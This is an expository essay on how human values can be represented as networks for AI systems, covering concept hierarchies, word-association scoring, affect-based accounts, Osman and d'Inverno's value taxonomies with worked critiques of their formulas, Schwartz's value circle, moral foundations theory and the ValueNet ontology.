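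Constantin's own experience suggests that a correct set of levels, if one exists, would be hard to find. She once tried to build a network for medical diagnosis, with nodes for diseases, symptoms and risk factors, and numbers on the edges taken from published studies. The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a node. One study might report that a risk factor makes a heart attack before the age of 50 more likely, while another reports that a different factor increases the number of heart attacks over a lifetime. Treating these outcomes as two nodes requires a figure for how they are related, which no paper is likely to supply, while treating them as one node leaves the two risk factors with strengths in different units. "Heart attack" therefore has no obvious boundaries, and "generosity" is unlikely to have clearer ones.

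A designer can remove the dependence on levels by storing, at each concept, only the difference between its value and that of the concept above it. If virtue, generosity and bringing soup are each worth 1, the stored numbers are 1, 0 and 0, and the total is 1. Inserting a new concept splits one difference into two that add up to the same amount, so the total stays at 1 whatever the new concept is worth. But this also removes the bonus for generality, and with it the feature that Constantin wanted to keep.

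### The lion and the fence

Constantin also shows that a list of active concepts can leave out what matters most. A lion is majestic on the far side of a fence but terrifying on the near side. Both situations activate the same two nodes, so their totals are equal whatever values "lion" and "fence" have. The same problem arises in moral cases, since "the nurse lied to the patient" and "the patient lied to the nurse" involve the same three concepts.

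One remedy is to create a separate node for each arrangement, such as "lion on this side of the fence". Constantin rejects this as horribly inefficient. An agent with concepts for a thousand kinds of object would have nearly half a million pairs to consider, even before distinguishing the ways each pair can be arranged. She proposes instead that the agent value survival and predict which situation is more likely to kill it. Suppose the lion's majesty is worth +5 and being killed is worth −1,000. If the chance of being killed is 0.0001 with the fence in between and 0.2 without it, the totals are +4.9 and −195.

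The sum now gives the right answer, but only because the prediction made by f already accounts for the lion's position. Constantin treats this process as a black box and says she does not know how to express this kind of prediction in the language of neural networks. She also does not explain how f combines the results of different kinds of inference. In the pool example, an activation of 0.3 was the probability of rain, but it could equally have meant that the concept fits the situation only partly, or that the situation brings it to mind only weakly.

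The last of these readings is risky. A photograph of a lion brings danger to mind but puts no one in danger, and a hospital brings death to mind but makes death less likely. If activation by association counts as much as activation by prediction, the agent will assign hospitals a lower value.

### Worth that travels along associations

Later researchers have tried fully specified rules for spreading moral scores by association, using records of the first words that come to people's minds when they hear a cue word. *Moral association graph* (Ramezani and Xu, 2024) scores a concept by the share of its associations that appear in a dictionary of moral words. "Cigarette" scores well above zero because people respond with words like "disgusting" and "bad". This method takes only one step through the network, and it measures whether a concept is morally charged, not whether it is good or bad.

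Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, let the scores travel further. Their network contains about 12,000 cue words, each with responses from 100 people. They gave 626 of the words starting scores of +1 for a virtue or −1 for a vice on five dimensions (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and then applied one rule:

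F(t+1) = α · S · F(t) + (1 − α) · F(0)

F(0) is the table of starting scores, F(t) is the table after t steps, and S contains the link strengths, adjusted for how strongly each word is connected overall. At each step, a fraction α of a word's score comes from its neighbours and the rest comes from its starting score. For the human network, α = 0.75 worked best.

Adding an intermediate concept also changes the scores under this rule, but in the opposite direction from Constantin's sum, where an extra concept raised the soup's score. In a network where "mother" starts at 1 for care and has a single link, to "life", the scores settle at 0.57 for "mother" and 0.43 for "life" when α is 0.75. Inserting "birth" between them, with links of equal strength, lowers the score for "life" to 0.16.

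Xiang and colleagues tested the scores against a crowdsourced dictionary of morally loaded words. The overall correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.20 for Ramezani and Xu's method. Correlations for Xiang and colleagues' scores ranged from 0.19 for authority to 0.47 for care. Longer paths through the network therefore carry a little moral information.

The scores that spread along the links also don't quite measure moral worth. The most negative concepts in the human network include "traitor", but also "vomit", "dirty" and "pain". The same network gave "immigrant" and "homosexual" markedly lower scores than a network built from a language model's associations did. *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 150 years of American English and found that names of diseases had more negative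 moral associations than random words. These results may well be accurate measurements of how people perceive things, but a care robot that used them as its values would rate a patient lower for being ill.

### Concepts marked by feeling

In Constantin's account, values start from pleasure, pain and similar experiences. Sotala explains more fully how a concept comes to have value, using a distinction from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Reward is what the agent receives in a given state, while the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. A full larder has high value because it reliably leads to meals, even though it is not itself rewarding.

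Suppose an agent can reach a rewarding state from any of four others. If it treats those four as similar, it can apply what it learns in one to the rest, so Sotala expects it to develop a single concept for them. He defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which we have received rewards, so that we come to value those situations for their own sake. The brain may store this value, at least in part, as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. On this account, an intrinsic value would survive if its link to the original reward were cut, while an instrumental value would lose its appeal.

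His evidence comes from several fields. DeepMind's agent for Atari games, published in 2015, represented screens from *Space Invaders* as close together when they had similar value, even if they looked different. In surveys, high-school students' feelings about health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in them, and Americans' feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it. Rats usually dislike intensely salty tastes, but start to want and like them when short of salt. Fear also spreads, so someone assaulted on a street may become afraid at the thought of walking there again, much as a learning agent passes the value of a state back to the states that lead to it.

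The Atari result is the weakest support for a claim about people, because the agent was trained to predict future reward and some grouping by value was to be expected. The surveys show that feelings and choices are correlated, but they would also be correlated if both depended on beliefs about the risks. The rat results are more informative because they suggest that the value of a concept is recomputed from the state of the body, so a fixed number for "salt" would be wrong in one state or the other. In Constantin's terms, either V has to change with context or f has to activate a further concept, such as relief from a deficiency.

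Sotala himself has a doubt about using affect. Wanting and liking depend on separate processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without the other. People can therefore want things they do not like, as in a compulsion. If wanting also guides behaviour, feelings of liking cannot contain the whole value function. He focuses on liking because it seems closer to what people truly care about, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Brain data cannot settle that choice, because it is a judgement about which of a person's motives should count.

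One of Sotala's examples raises a further difficulty. A person who fears snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then grow anxious about any situation in which someone might invite her to one. The example supports his claim that feelings spread between related concepts. But if values are concepts marked by feeling, she now has a negative value for invitations, and she would probably describe this aversion as a problem she wants to be rid of. Sotala can represent that wish as a second feeling, attached to the concept of being phobic. He concedes that his framework does not fully explain such conflicts and is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

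He proposes giving a machine a map of a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, which it could use to rank outcomes. In a blog post on the neuroscience of values, Beren also locates values in webs of association and feeling, but thinks language and culture shape these webs more than reward does. If so, a machine would learn more about someone's values from the conversations she grew up with than from a record of what has pleased her. Beren expects many details of the proposal to be wrong.

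### Maps of people's own reasons

Sotala connects his definition to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral judgements are mostly quick intuitions, for which people find reasons afterwards. Peter Levine starts from the opposite assumption, that the reasons people give are worth recording. His *An alternative to Moral Foundations Theory* describes a pilot study with 18 friends and colleagues. He asked them to write down the principles they try to live by, the truths about life that affect their important choices, and the methods they trust for making moral decisions. In an interview, each person saw these ideas as dots scattered on a plane, linked the ones that seemed closely related and explained the links, often adding new ideas. Levine then put all the resulting maps on one plane and invited the participants to link their ideas to each other's.

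The maps averaged 20.7 ideas per person, and the combined network had 375 ideas and 1,283 links. In *envisioning morality as a network*, Levine accepts a link if one idea implies another, sets a precedent for it, is analogous to it or is a compelling example of it. These links therefore mean something different from those in Constantin's hierarchy or in word-association data. Levine also sees no reason to arrange the ideas as a utilitarian might, in a tree with general principles at the root. In *morality as a network (revisited)*, he objects to such a tree because anyone who doubts the root can then doubt everything that depends on it.

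The participants also filled in Haidt's questionnaire, which scores people on the same five dimensions that Xiang and colleagues used. The questionnaire and the maps could disagree sharply. One participant, a liberal Catholic, scored 20 for purity, among the highest in the group, but Levine reports that she mentioned no ideas about purity. Her map centred on openness, friendship, love and justice. She and an atheist who scored 9 for purity connected their networks through humility, deliberation and justice. Because the participants were 18 people Levine already knew, the study cannot establish how common such disagreement is. It does show that a designer who asks people for their reasons may get different nodes for the same person than one who measures their reactions.

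Levine's maps don't assign numbers for worth, but an idea's centrality in the network could serve as a substitute. "Humility" appeared in five people's maps and ranked fourth among the 375 ideas on two standard measures of centrality. In another map, Levine counts one node as having 7 of the 24 links, or 29%. An idea's share of links may not match its importance, so using these percentages as weights could be misleading. For example, a person may be certain that torture is wrong but link that belief to little else, even if she connects "balance" to everything she does. Levine advises people with highly centralized networks to ask whether the central ideas deserve their weight. He imagines a man called Aaron who brings every discussion back to one non-negotiable value, which makes deliberation with him impossible.

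Some links also record conflict. Levine believes that all human beings have equal value and that his primary obligations are to his own family, and he links the two beliefs as a tension. A program that had to produce a verdict would need a rule for such a link, such as subtracting one belief from the other, following the stronger one, or reporting that it has no answer. Levine offers no rule because he designed the maps to help people reflect on their ideas. He admires people who are aware of such tensions more than people who simplify their principles to remove them.

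## Tying an abstract value to something a machine can measure

Levine's participants could link "humility" to "justice" without saying how an observer would recognise either one. A machine that has to act on justice also needs a grounding, which is a rule that ties an abstract value to something observable.

*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) makes grounding part of the definition of a value. Its main example is fairness in uHelp, an app from Osman's research institute in Barcelona that lets people ask their social network for everyday help, such as lending chairs for a party or covering a shift at work. When the researchers discussed the app with an association of single parents, fairness meant balanced give and take, without members who constantly asked for help and never offered any. A community that supports older people rejected this idea because it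 wanted its older members to feel free to ask for help without giving any back. There, fairness meant that the volunteers shared the work evenly. Enforcing the parents' version in that community would shut out the older people the app was meant to help.

### Labels, properties and edges

Osman and d'Inverno represent a value as a value taxonomy, which has three parts:

V = (N, E, I)

N is a set of nodes, E is a set of edges running from more general nodes to more specific ones, and I gives nodes a number for their importance. Some nodes are only labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Others are properties, meaning statements that a program can check against the state of the world. The taxonomy for fairness in uHelp looks like this:

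- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - p₁: a member's requests are in proportion to the member's offers of help
      - p₂: a member's requests are in proportion to how often others chose the member to help
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - p₃: tasks are spread evenly over the volunteers
    - Fitting reward (no property yet)

A node can have more than one parent. For example, "equal treatment" is a more specific form of both "social justice" and "equality". No path along the edges may return to its starting node, so the taxonomy is a directed acyclic graph.

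Properties can only be leaves, so no node can sit below them. Osman and d'Inverno think it would be odd for a concrete test to count as more general than an abstract concept. If one property could sit below another, a program would also have to verify that the upper one covers the lower one, and designers would have to decide whether a property's depth affects its weight. A leaf can also be a label, such as "fitting reward", which has no property because nobody has specified one for uHelp.

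A property can describe the action itself rather than its outcome, such as whether it involves a lie, so people who think some acts are wrong whatever their results can also use the model.

This structure comes partly from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's work on values in engineering design. As Osman and d'Inverno describe them, van de Poel's hierarchies can have any number of levels and can change in several ways. New values may emerge, existing ones may become more or less relevant or important, and people may revise how they understand a value or how they translate it into norms and design requirements. The uHelp example involves the last two kinds of change, since both communities kept the word "fairness" but disagreed about what belonged under it.

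### Weights that have to agree

In the uHelp example, importance runs from −1 (opposition) through 0 (indifference) to 1 (utmost importance). Osman and d'Inverno require the weights to be coherent, so that a general concept cannot be very important if everything under it is unimportant. A parent's importance must be some aggregate of its children's, and the aggregate must meet three conditions:

- Symmetry: the order of the children makes no difference.
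- Idempotence: if all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
- Monotonicity: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

These conditions keep the parent between its least and its most important child. To see why, raise every child to the level of the highest one. By monotonicity the parent's importance cannot fall, and by idempotence it now equals the highest child's, so it cannot have been above that level before. The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit. Aggregates of this kind are averaging operators, and Osman and d'Inverno pick the simplest:

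I(parent) = sum of the children's importance / number of children

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz also averages when he scores groups of related values. But the maximum, minimum and median also satisfy the three conditions. If reciprocity has importance 0.9 and fair treatment 0.1, fairness has importance 0.5 under the mean and 0.9 under the maximum. Someone who cares intensely about one kind of fairness arguably cares intensely about fairness, which the mean cannot express.

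Few people will rate every node, so Osman and d'Inverno provide an algorithm that calculates the missing weights. It treats a parent's weight as the mean of its children's weights. If a user rates fairness at 0.5 and one of its two children, reciprocity, at 0.8, the algorithm gives the other child, fair treatment, 0.2. If several children lack a weight, and so does everything below them, they share the remainder equally. If the parent has no weight, it gets the mean of the children that do, and the unrated children get the same number. If the user's ratings contradict each other, the program reports an error and stops.

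The algorithm can attribute to users opinions they never expressed. If a user rates fairness at 0.2 and reciprocity at 0.8, the algorithm assigns fair treatment a value of −0.4, which means she opposes it. If she rates fairness at 0.8 and reciprocity at 0.2, it assigns fair treatment 1.4, which is off the scale. The published algorithm does not check for either case.

Users may also rank values instead of giving numbers, and Osman and d'Inverno consider a ranking easy to convert into weights. Three doctors at a Barcelona hospital, for instance, ranked justice first, then avoiding harm, then autonomy, then doing good. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fit that ranking, but so do 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the choice between them can change the verdict, as with the care robot.

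### One graph, different weights

Communities can share a taxonomy and set their own weights for its properties. In Osman and d'Inverno's illustration, the community for older people gives p₁ and p₂ a weight of 0 and p₃ a weight of 0.9. The single parents, who have come to favor sharing the work evenly, revise their weights for p₁, p₂ and p₃ to 0.8, 0 and 0.7.

A weight of 0 switches a property off without deleting it. An optional display step hides the branches that lead only to such properties, but they remain in the graph as defined and still affect the averages. Osman and d'Inverno describe the concepts above p₃ as inheriting its weight of 0.9 in the older people's community. If their algorithm runs on the whole graph, however, reciprocity gets 0 and fair treatment gets 0.9, so fairness gets the mean, 0.45. Fairness would then have half the weight for this community only because the graph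 still contains another community's definition of it.

### Testing the alignment score

To judge how well some behaviour fits a taxonomy, a program multiplies each property's importance by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, adds up the products and divides by the number of properties:

A = Σ I(p) · s(p) / n

Here s(p) is the degree of satisfaction and n is the number of properties. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, a mutual-aid community gives p₁ a weight of 1 and p₃ a weight of 0.5. Incentives to volunteer satisfy p₁ to degree 0.5, and rules that spread the tasks satisfy p₃ to degree 0.9. The score is

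(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475

On a scale that runs up to 1, this looks like a mediocre result. But a community that satisfied both properties completely would score only (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Osman and d'Inverno call the formula a weighted average, but an ordinary weighted average divides by the total weight, which here is 1.5. That would give 0.63 for the example and 1 for full satisfaction. (If some weights were negative, the divisor would have to be the total of their sizes.)

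Properties with zero weight cause a further problem. If p₂ is counted with a weight of 0, the sum stays the same but n rises from 2 to 3, and the score drops from 0.475 to about 0.317. Osman and d'Inverno probably intend to leave such properties out, since they describe averaging over "relevant" ones and divide by 2 in their example. But their definition of a context-specific taxonomy keeps every node, so a programmer who followed it literally would get the lower score.

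The choice can even reverse a comparison. Suppose the single parents and the older people's community, with the weights given earlier, both satisfy all their properties completely:

| Community | Weights of p₁, p₂, p₃ | Score without zero weights | Score with zero weights | Score divided by total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | 0.8, 0, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Older people | 0, 0, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |

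Each community has done everything it considers fair, but one appears fairer than the other whichever of the first two methods the programmer uses.

This matters when someone compares communities, sets a pass mark, or tracks a score over time while the taxonomy grows. A single community can ignore it when comparing two policies under the same taxonomy, because the divisor is the same for both.

### A ratio that is upside down

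The score also depends on how a program calculates the degrees of satisfaction, and here the preprint contains a more serious error. Its formal definition of p₁ is

requests / offers > 1

With R standing for this ratio, the degree of satisfaction is

s(p₁) = (R − 1) / (R_max − 1) if R > 1, and R − 1 otherwise

R_max is the largest ratio that the designer allows for. If a community makes five requests for every offer and R_max is 9, then s(p₁) = 4/8 = 0.5. With the same weights and result for p₃ as in the worked example, its total is also the same, 0.475. A community with five offers for every request has R = 0.2, s(p₁) = −0.8 and a total of −0.175. The formula therefore counts asking for more than one gives as fairness. The member whom the single parents complained about, who keeps asking and never offers, has a ratio with a denominator of zero. If the program caps the ratio at R_max, that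 member gets the highest score, 1.

This is almost certainly a slip. In defining a taxonomy, Osman and d'Inverno give the example of a member offering help more often than asking for it. They also attribute the 0.5 for p₁ to incentives to volunteer, although more volunteering would lower the score under the formula. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), their conference paper on the model, gives the same two equations, as does the version they posted in February 2026. Osman and d'Inverno present the ratio as a simple illustration, so the app may well work differently.

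Turning the ratio the right way up does not settle what the formula should be. The following table compares the published version with three alternatives for communities in which members mostly take, give and take equally, or mostly give (the alternatives are illustrative):

| Formula for "balanced give and take" | 5 requests per offer | 1 request per offer | 5 offers per request |
|---|---|---|---|
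| Published formula, R_max = 9 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Same formula, with offers / requests | −0.8 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Offers / requests, at most 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller number / larger number | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The last three rows represent different moral views. In the second row, more generosity is always fairer, and a perfectly balanced community gets no credit. The third row penalises only those who take more than they give, which is closest to what the single parents asked for. The fourth row treats giving too much and taking too much as equally unfair.

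The choice between p₁ and p₂ is also a moral one. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that uHelp begins with p₂, which counts how often others choose a member to help. Some willing volunteers are never chosen, so the app stops them from asking for help. Adding p₁ solves this by counting offers, but offers take little effort, and a member could make many that nobody is likely to accept.

For p₃, a program measures the distance Δ between the actual distribution of tasks and a perfectly even one. If Δ is below a threshold ε, the degree of satisfaction is 1 − Δ/ε. With a distance of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.2, the degree is 0.9. If an engineer tightens the threshold to 0.04, the degree falls to 0.5, although the volunteers are doing the same work.

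In Osman and d'Inverno's account, the people who will use a system discuss the labels, and engineers define the properties. This leaves much of the moral decision to the engineers. The diagram users see would have the same labels, edges and weights under all four formulas in the table. The coherence check would not reveal a wrong formula either, because it only compares weights. The most direct way to find one is to run the formula on cases where people already agree about the answer, such as a member who takes constantly and gives nothing.

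### Counting only the leaves

The alignment score is calculated only from properties, so a good deed does not get extra points for each general concept above it, unlike the soup in Constantin's sum. Designers can insert a new label between "fairness" and "reciprocity" without changing the score, as long as the properties keep their weights.

Even if labels add nothing to the score, Osman and d'Inverno keep them for the benefit of people, while accepting that a machine may need only the properties to check behaviour. When the older people's community objected to balanced give and take, everyone could attach different meanings to the shared label "fairness" and argue about them.

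The score still depends on how many properties the engineers write. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ all have a weight of 1, the concept of give and take determines two thirds of the score only because it has two properties. Designers could prevent this by dividing one weight among the properties of the same concept.

An optional variant in the preprint reintroduces repeated counting by multiplying each property's contribution by the number of paths that lead down to it. "Equal treatment" is under both "social justice" and "equality", which are both under "universalism", so a property that grounds equal treatment has two paths from the top. If that property is the only one, has a weight of 1 and is fully satisfied, the score is 2, although the scale is supposed to end at 1. Removing one of these paths would halve the score without any change in behaviour. A designer who thinks serving two values should count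 for more than serving one can already express that through the property's weight. The conference paper leaves this variant out.

### Four principles in a Barcelona hospital

Osman's group is also applying the approach at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The values are the four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's decisions) and justice (treating patients fairly). *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) proposes tools to help staff decide when to follow a medical protocol and when to break it. The hospital already has a system that patients and staff use to choose how intensively to treat someone at the end of life. *Medical Protocols*, a page from VALAWAI, the EU-funded project behind this work, describes a planned tool that would add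 feedback about values to that system.

Finding properties for the four principles has been slow, and in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues report several months of intensive discussions with three doctors in 2023 and 2024. For beneficence and non-maleficence, the doctors helped choose 13 facts about a patient, including frailty, expected survival, independence in daily life and level of discomfort. The program compares these before and after treatment. In the simplest version, it subtracts each later number from the earlier one and adds up the differences, so a fall in discomfort from 3 to 1 contributes +2. Higher independence is better, so the same subtraction would count a recovery as a loss unless that scale were reversed. The researchers recognise that each scale has to be designed with this in mind. They describe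 the equations for these two principles as clear, but leave the exact functions to a later study.

For autonomy, the discussions produced three rules. Staff must inform patients about the effects of having and not having a treatment (unless the patient prefers not to know), respect the patient's wishes, and not pressure the patient. The program is supposed to have one yes-or-no variable for each rule. But the published variables are whether the patient understood the instructions, was informed about the options, and decided independently. None of them records whether staff followed the patient's decision. A well-informed patient could freely refuse a treatment and receive it anyway while unconscious, and the case would still get the full score for autonomy. As with the upside-down ratio, nobody could discover this problem from the label.

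Justice has no variables. To judge whether one patient's treatment was just, a program would have to compare it with the treatment of similar patients, and the researchers have not yet identified rules for doing so. Yet the three doctors in Osman and d'Inverno's account ranked this principle highest. In a value taxonomy, a value without a property adds nothing to the alignment score, however important it is.

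Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed a study to derive a formula from the judgements of medical staff. They plan to develop 150 synthetic cases from 75 real ones and recruit ten doctors and nurses. Each participant would predict how patients' conditions will change in 15 cases. In 45 other cases, the participant would say whether an action promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle, so that three people judge every case. A program would then search for the arithmetic formula that best reproduces these judgements, with a penalty for complicated formulas.

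This is a promising way to catch the kind of error in the uHelp ratio, because a formula that favours greedy members would conflict with people's judgements of actual cases. The search has a flaw of its own, however. As written, it allows the participant's answer to appear in the formula as an input. The shortest formula with a perfect fit is then the answer itself, which says nothing about the patient. That is easy to correct, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not yet report any results from the study. (Other researchers learn explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).)

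The group has also moved away from adding up weighted values. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning from clinicians' judgements how well each action fits each principle, then keeping only the Pareto-optimal actions. An action is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better on one principle and at least as good on all the others. The user picks one of these actions, and the protocol makes it obligatory for patients in the given condition.

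Requiring only Pareto optimality avoids having to weigh autonomy against health, but it may rule out very little. In the care-robot example, forcing the pill, reminding the patient and staying silent are all Pareto-optimal, because each does better than the others on one value only by doing worse on the other. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that the resulting protocol will be aligned with all four principles by construction, but a protocol that forces medication could also meet this standard. They report no experiments and leave tests on the hospital's own protocols for future work.

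*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) places these projects in a wider plan. A value-aware system would learn and formally represent people's values, keep the behaviour of individual agents and groups in line with them, and explain that behaviour in terms of those values. Parts of the plan already exist as software, including uHelp, which is available in app stores, and the algorithm for filling in missing weights. But Osman and d'Inverno do not report asking uHelp's members whether a community with a higher score for fairness is actually fairer.

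## How values are related: kinds, oppositions and formal ontologies

Every edge in Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomy means the same thing, namely that the lower node is a more specific form of the upper one. Values are related in other ways too. Surgery serves health, ambition competes with helping others, and Ann holds values that Ben does not share. A graph can have edges for all of these relations, but each kind supports different conclusions:

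| Relation | Example | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific than | Reciprocity is a kind of fairness | Whatever is true of all fairness is true of reciprocity | Whatever is true of reciprocity is true of all fairness |
| A means to | Surgery serves health | Surgery is worth something if it is likely to improve health | Surgery is worth something to a healthy patient |
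| Compatible with | Achievement goes with power | One action can often serve both | Whatever is compatible with power is compatible with achievement |
| Opposed to | Achievement competes with benevolence | Pursuing one often costs some of the other | Pursuing achievement is wrong |
| Violated by | Harm violates care | Harming someone counts against an act | The act is wrong overall |
| Held by | Ann values tradition | Ann will probably want to keep old customs | Tradition is valuable |

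Using one kind of edge for several of these relations will lead to false conclusions. If a program treats the edge from surgery to health as "is a kind of", surgery counts as a form of health and keeps its value even for a healthy patient. If it treats "opposed to" as "violated by", a student who stays at home to study violates benevolence. Some graphs also contain priority edges, such as "health before privacy", which may hold in one situation but not in another.

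### The Schwartz circle

The best-known theory of which values are compatible and which are opposed comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* traces it to a 1970s questionnaire in which Milton Rokeach asked people to rank 18 life goals and, separately, 18 ways of behaving. Schwartz and his colleague Bilsky analysed such data with a statistical method that plots values as points on a map, and the points formed a circle. Two points are close together if people who consider one value important tend to consider the other important too.

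Schwartz later developed his own questionnaires. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) describes two of them. In one, people rate 57 values, such as equality, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In the other, they read descriptions of what matters to 21 people and say how similar they are to each person.

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, distinguishes ten values. In order around the circle, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people one knows) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), which is next to self-direction again. They form four larger groups:

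- Openness to change: self-direction and stimulation
- Self-enhancement: achievement and power
- Conservation: security, conformity and tradition
- Self-transcendence: benevolence and universalism

Hedonism has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

Neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle have similar motivations, so people can often pursue both at once. For example, personal success tends to strengthen a person's social position, which serves both achievement and power. Compatibility weakens with distance around the circle, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when someone seeking success neglects people who need help. A program that chained together the compatibility links between neighbours would go from achievement through power, security, conformity and tradition to benevolence, and wrongly conclude that achievement and benevolence are compatible.

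The circle also predicts that if an attitude is most strongly linked to one value, its links to the other values will weaken steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz tested part of this prediction on more than 35,000 Europeans, who said whether gay people should be free to live as they wish. Conformity and tradition were linked to opposing this freedom, as he expected, while hedonism and universalism were linked to supporting it.

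These are the goals that guide people, whether or not the goals are moral, which is why the list includes power. A high score for power describes what a person wants, but it doesn't give a machine a reason to help that person dominate others.

### How far the circle holds

Schwartz reports support for the circle from 67 nations, but researchers have repeatedly found that it fits poorer countries less well. Rudnev and his co-authors, who include Schwartz himself, examined this with 376 samples from 104 countries. For each sample, they calculated how the four larger groups of values correlate:

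| Pair of value groups | Position on the circle | Range of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change and conservation | Opposite | −0.86 to −0.45 |
| Self-enhancement and self-transcendence | Opposite | −0.76 to −0.26 |
| Openness to change and self-transcendence; conservation and self-enhancement | Adjacent | −0.72 to 0.08 |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Adjacent | −0.36 to 0.60 |
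| Conservation and self-transcendence | Adjacent | −0.45 to 0.55 |

The two oppositions appeared in every sample, which strongly supports half of the theory. The evidence for adjacency was weaker, since openness to change correlated negatively with self-transcendence in 375 of the 376 samples, although these groups are neighbours on the circle. Individuals can still hold both, and Rudnev and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 20% of a European sample considered both highly important. In poorer countries the circle nearly collapsed into a line from concern for oneself to concern for society. National income alone explained up to 40% of the differences between countries in some of these correlations.

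The negative correlations depend partly on how Rudnev and colleagues processed the answers. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from all of that person's answers. The adjusted scores measure how important a value is relative to the person's other values, and each person's scores sum to roughly zero. If four scores vary equally and always sum to zero, their correlations average −1/3, whatever people think about the values. Without the subtraction, almost all the correlations were positive, even between opposites, though their order was similar.

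A designer can therefore take from the circle that some pairs of values are less compatible than others. An edge labelled "opposed" should not mean that nobody can care about both, or that every act serving one harms the other. (Researchers have also looked for the circle in the internal activations of language models.)

De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano (2022) mention another criticism in *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology*, which is that Schwartz fixed the list of values in advance and tested it afterwards. Schwartz points out that researchers in 18 countries added values they thought were missing, and none of these required an eleventh category. The number of categories matters less than it seems, because Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, which a later version of his theory divides into 19 values.

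### Moral foundations theory

The five dimensions that Xiang and colleagues used for their word scores come from a rival account, moral foundations theory, by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and others. The current version has six pairs, each made up of a value and its violation:

- Care and harm
- Fairness and cheating
- Loyalty and betrayal
- Authority and subversion
- Sanctity (or purity) and degradation
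- Liberty and oppression, a later addition

Each pair supposedly has its own psychological or evolutionary origin. Care, for example, comes from attachment and empathy, and sanctity from disgust. The pairs are meant to be universal, but what counts as harm or degradation varies between cultures.

"Opposite" means something different in Schwartz's theory than in moral foundations theory. On Schwartz's circle, the opposite of benevolence is achievement, which most people also want. In moral foundations theory, the opposite of care is harm, which is the failure or reverse of care. Moral foundations theory also doesn't arrange values in a circle, so it contains no general claim about whether loyalty competes with fairness. A referee whose brother commits a foul can use the theory to name these two values but not to predict how they will interact.

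### How a reasoner derives new statements

A formal ontology represents such relations precisely enough for a program to draw conclusions from them. Many researchers write ontologies in OWL, the Web Ontology Language. An OWL ontology contains individuals (such as Ann), classes of individuals (such as nurses) and properties that connect individuals (such as "looks after"). Its axioms are statements about these elements, and a program called a reasoner works out what follows from the axioms.

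Two axioms adapted from ValueNet, an ontology of values by De Giorgis and colleagues, show how this works:

Benevolence ⊑ SelfTranscendence

SelfTranscendence ⊑ ∃focus.SocialFocus ⊓ ∀focus.SocialFocus

The symbol ⊑ means "is a subclass of", ⊓ means "and", ∃ means "has at least one", and ∀ means "has only". The second axiom requires every case of self-transcendence to have a social focus and no other focus. If a user enters Ann's visit to a sick neighbour as a case of benevolence, the reasoner infers that the visit is also a case of self-transcendence and has a social focus.

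A reasoner can also detect contradictions. Suppose the ontology declares social and personal focus to be disjoint, so nothing can belong to both classes. If a user then gives Ann's visit a personal focus, the reasoner reports an inconsistency.

OWL makes the open-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the database as unknown rather than false. If nobody has recorded whether a patient refused her medicine, the reasoner will not infer that she agreed to take it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a rule such as "remind her unless she has refused" needs more than plain OWL.

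### Values as frames in ValueNet

ValueNet treats a value as a frame, a general pattern for a type of situation, with roles that people and things can fill. A frame for shame, for instance, has roles for the person who feels it and for whatever caused it. A particular situation satisfies a frame when it fits the pattern. This resembles the view that states of affairs are the bearers of value, except that ValueNet classifies situations without scoring their worth numerically.

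It also separates the value from the people who hold it. Its types of situation include an agent's commitment to a value, recognition that a value is present, and appraisal of something in the light of a value. For example, a museum guide can recognise patriotism in a painting without being patriotic.

ValueNet encodes the two psychological theories in separate modules. The Schwartz module has classes for the 19 values, for the larger groups that contain them, and for their focus (personal or social) and attitude (growth or self-protection). A property called "opposing value motivation" links each of the four main groups to the group opposite it on the circle. In the module for moral foundations theory, each pair has exactly one value and one violation, joined by a different property, "opposed to". Using two properties distinguishes competing with a value from violating it.

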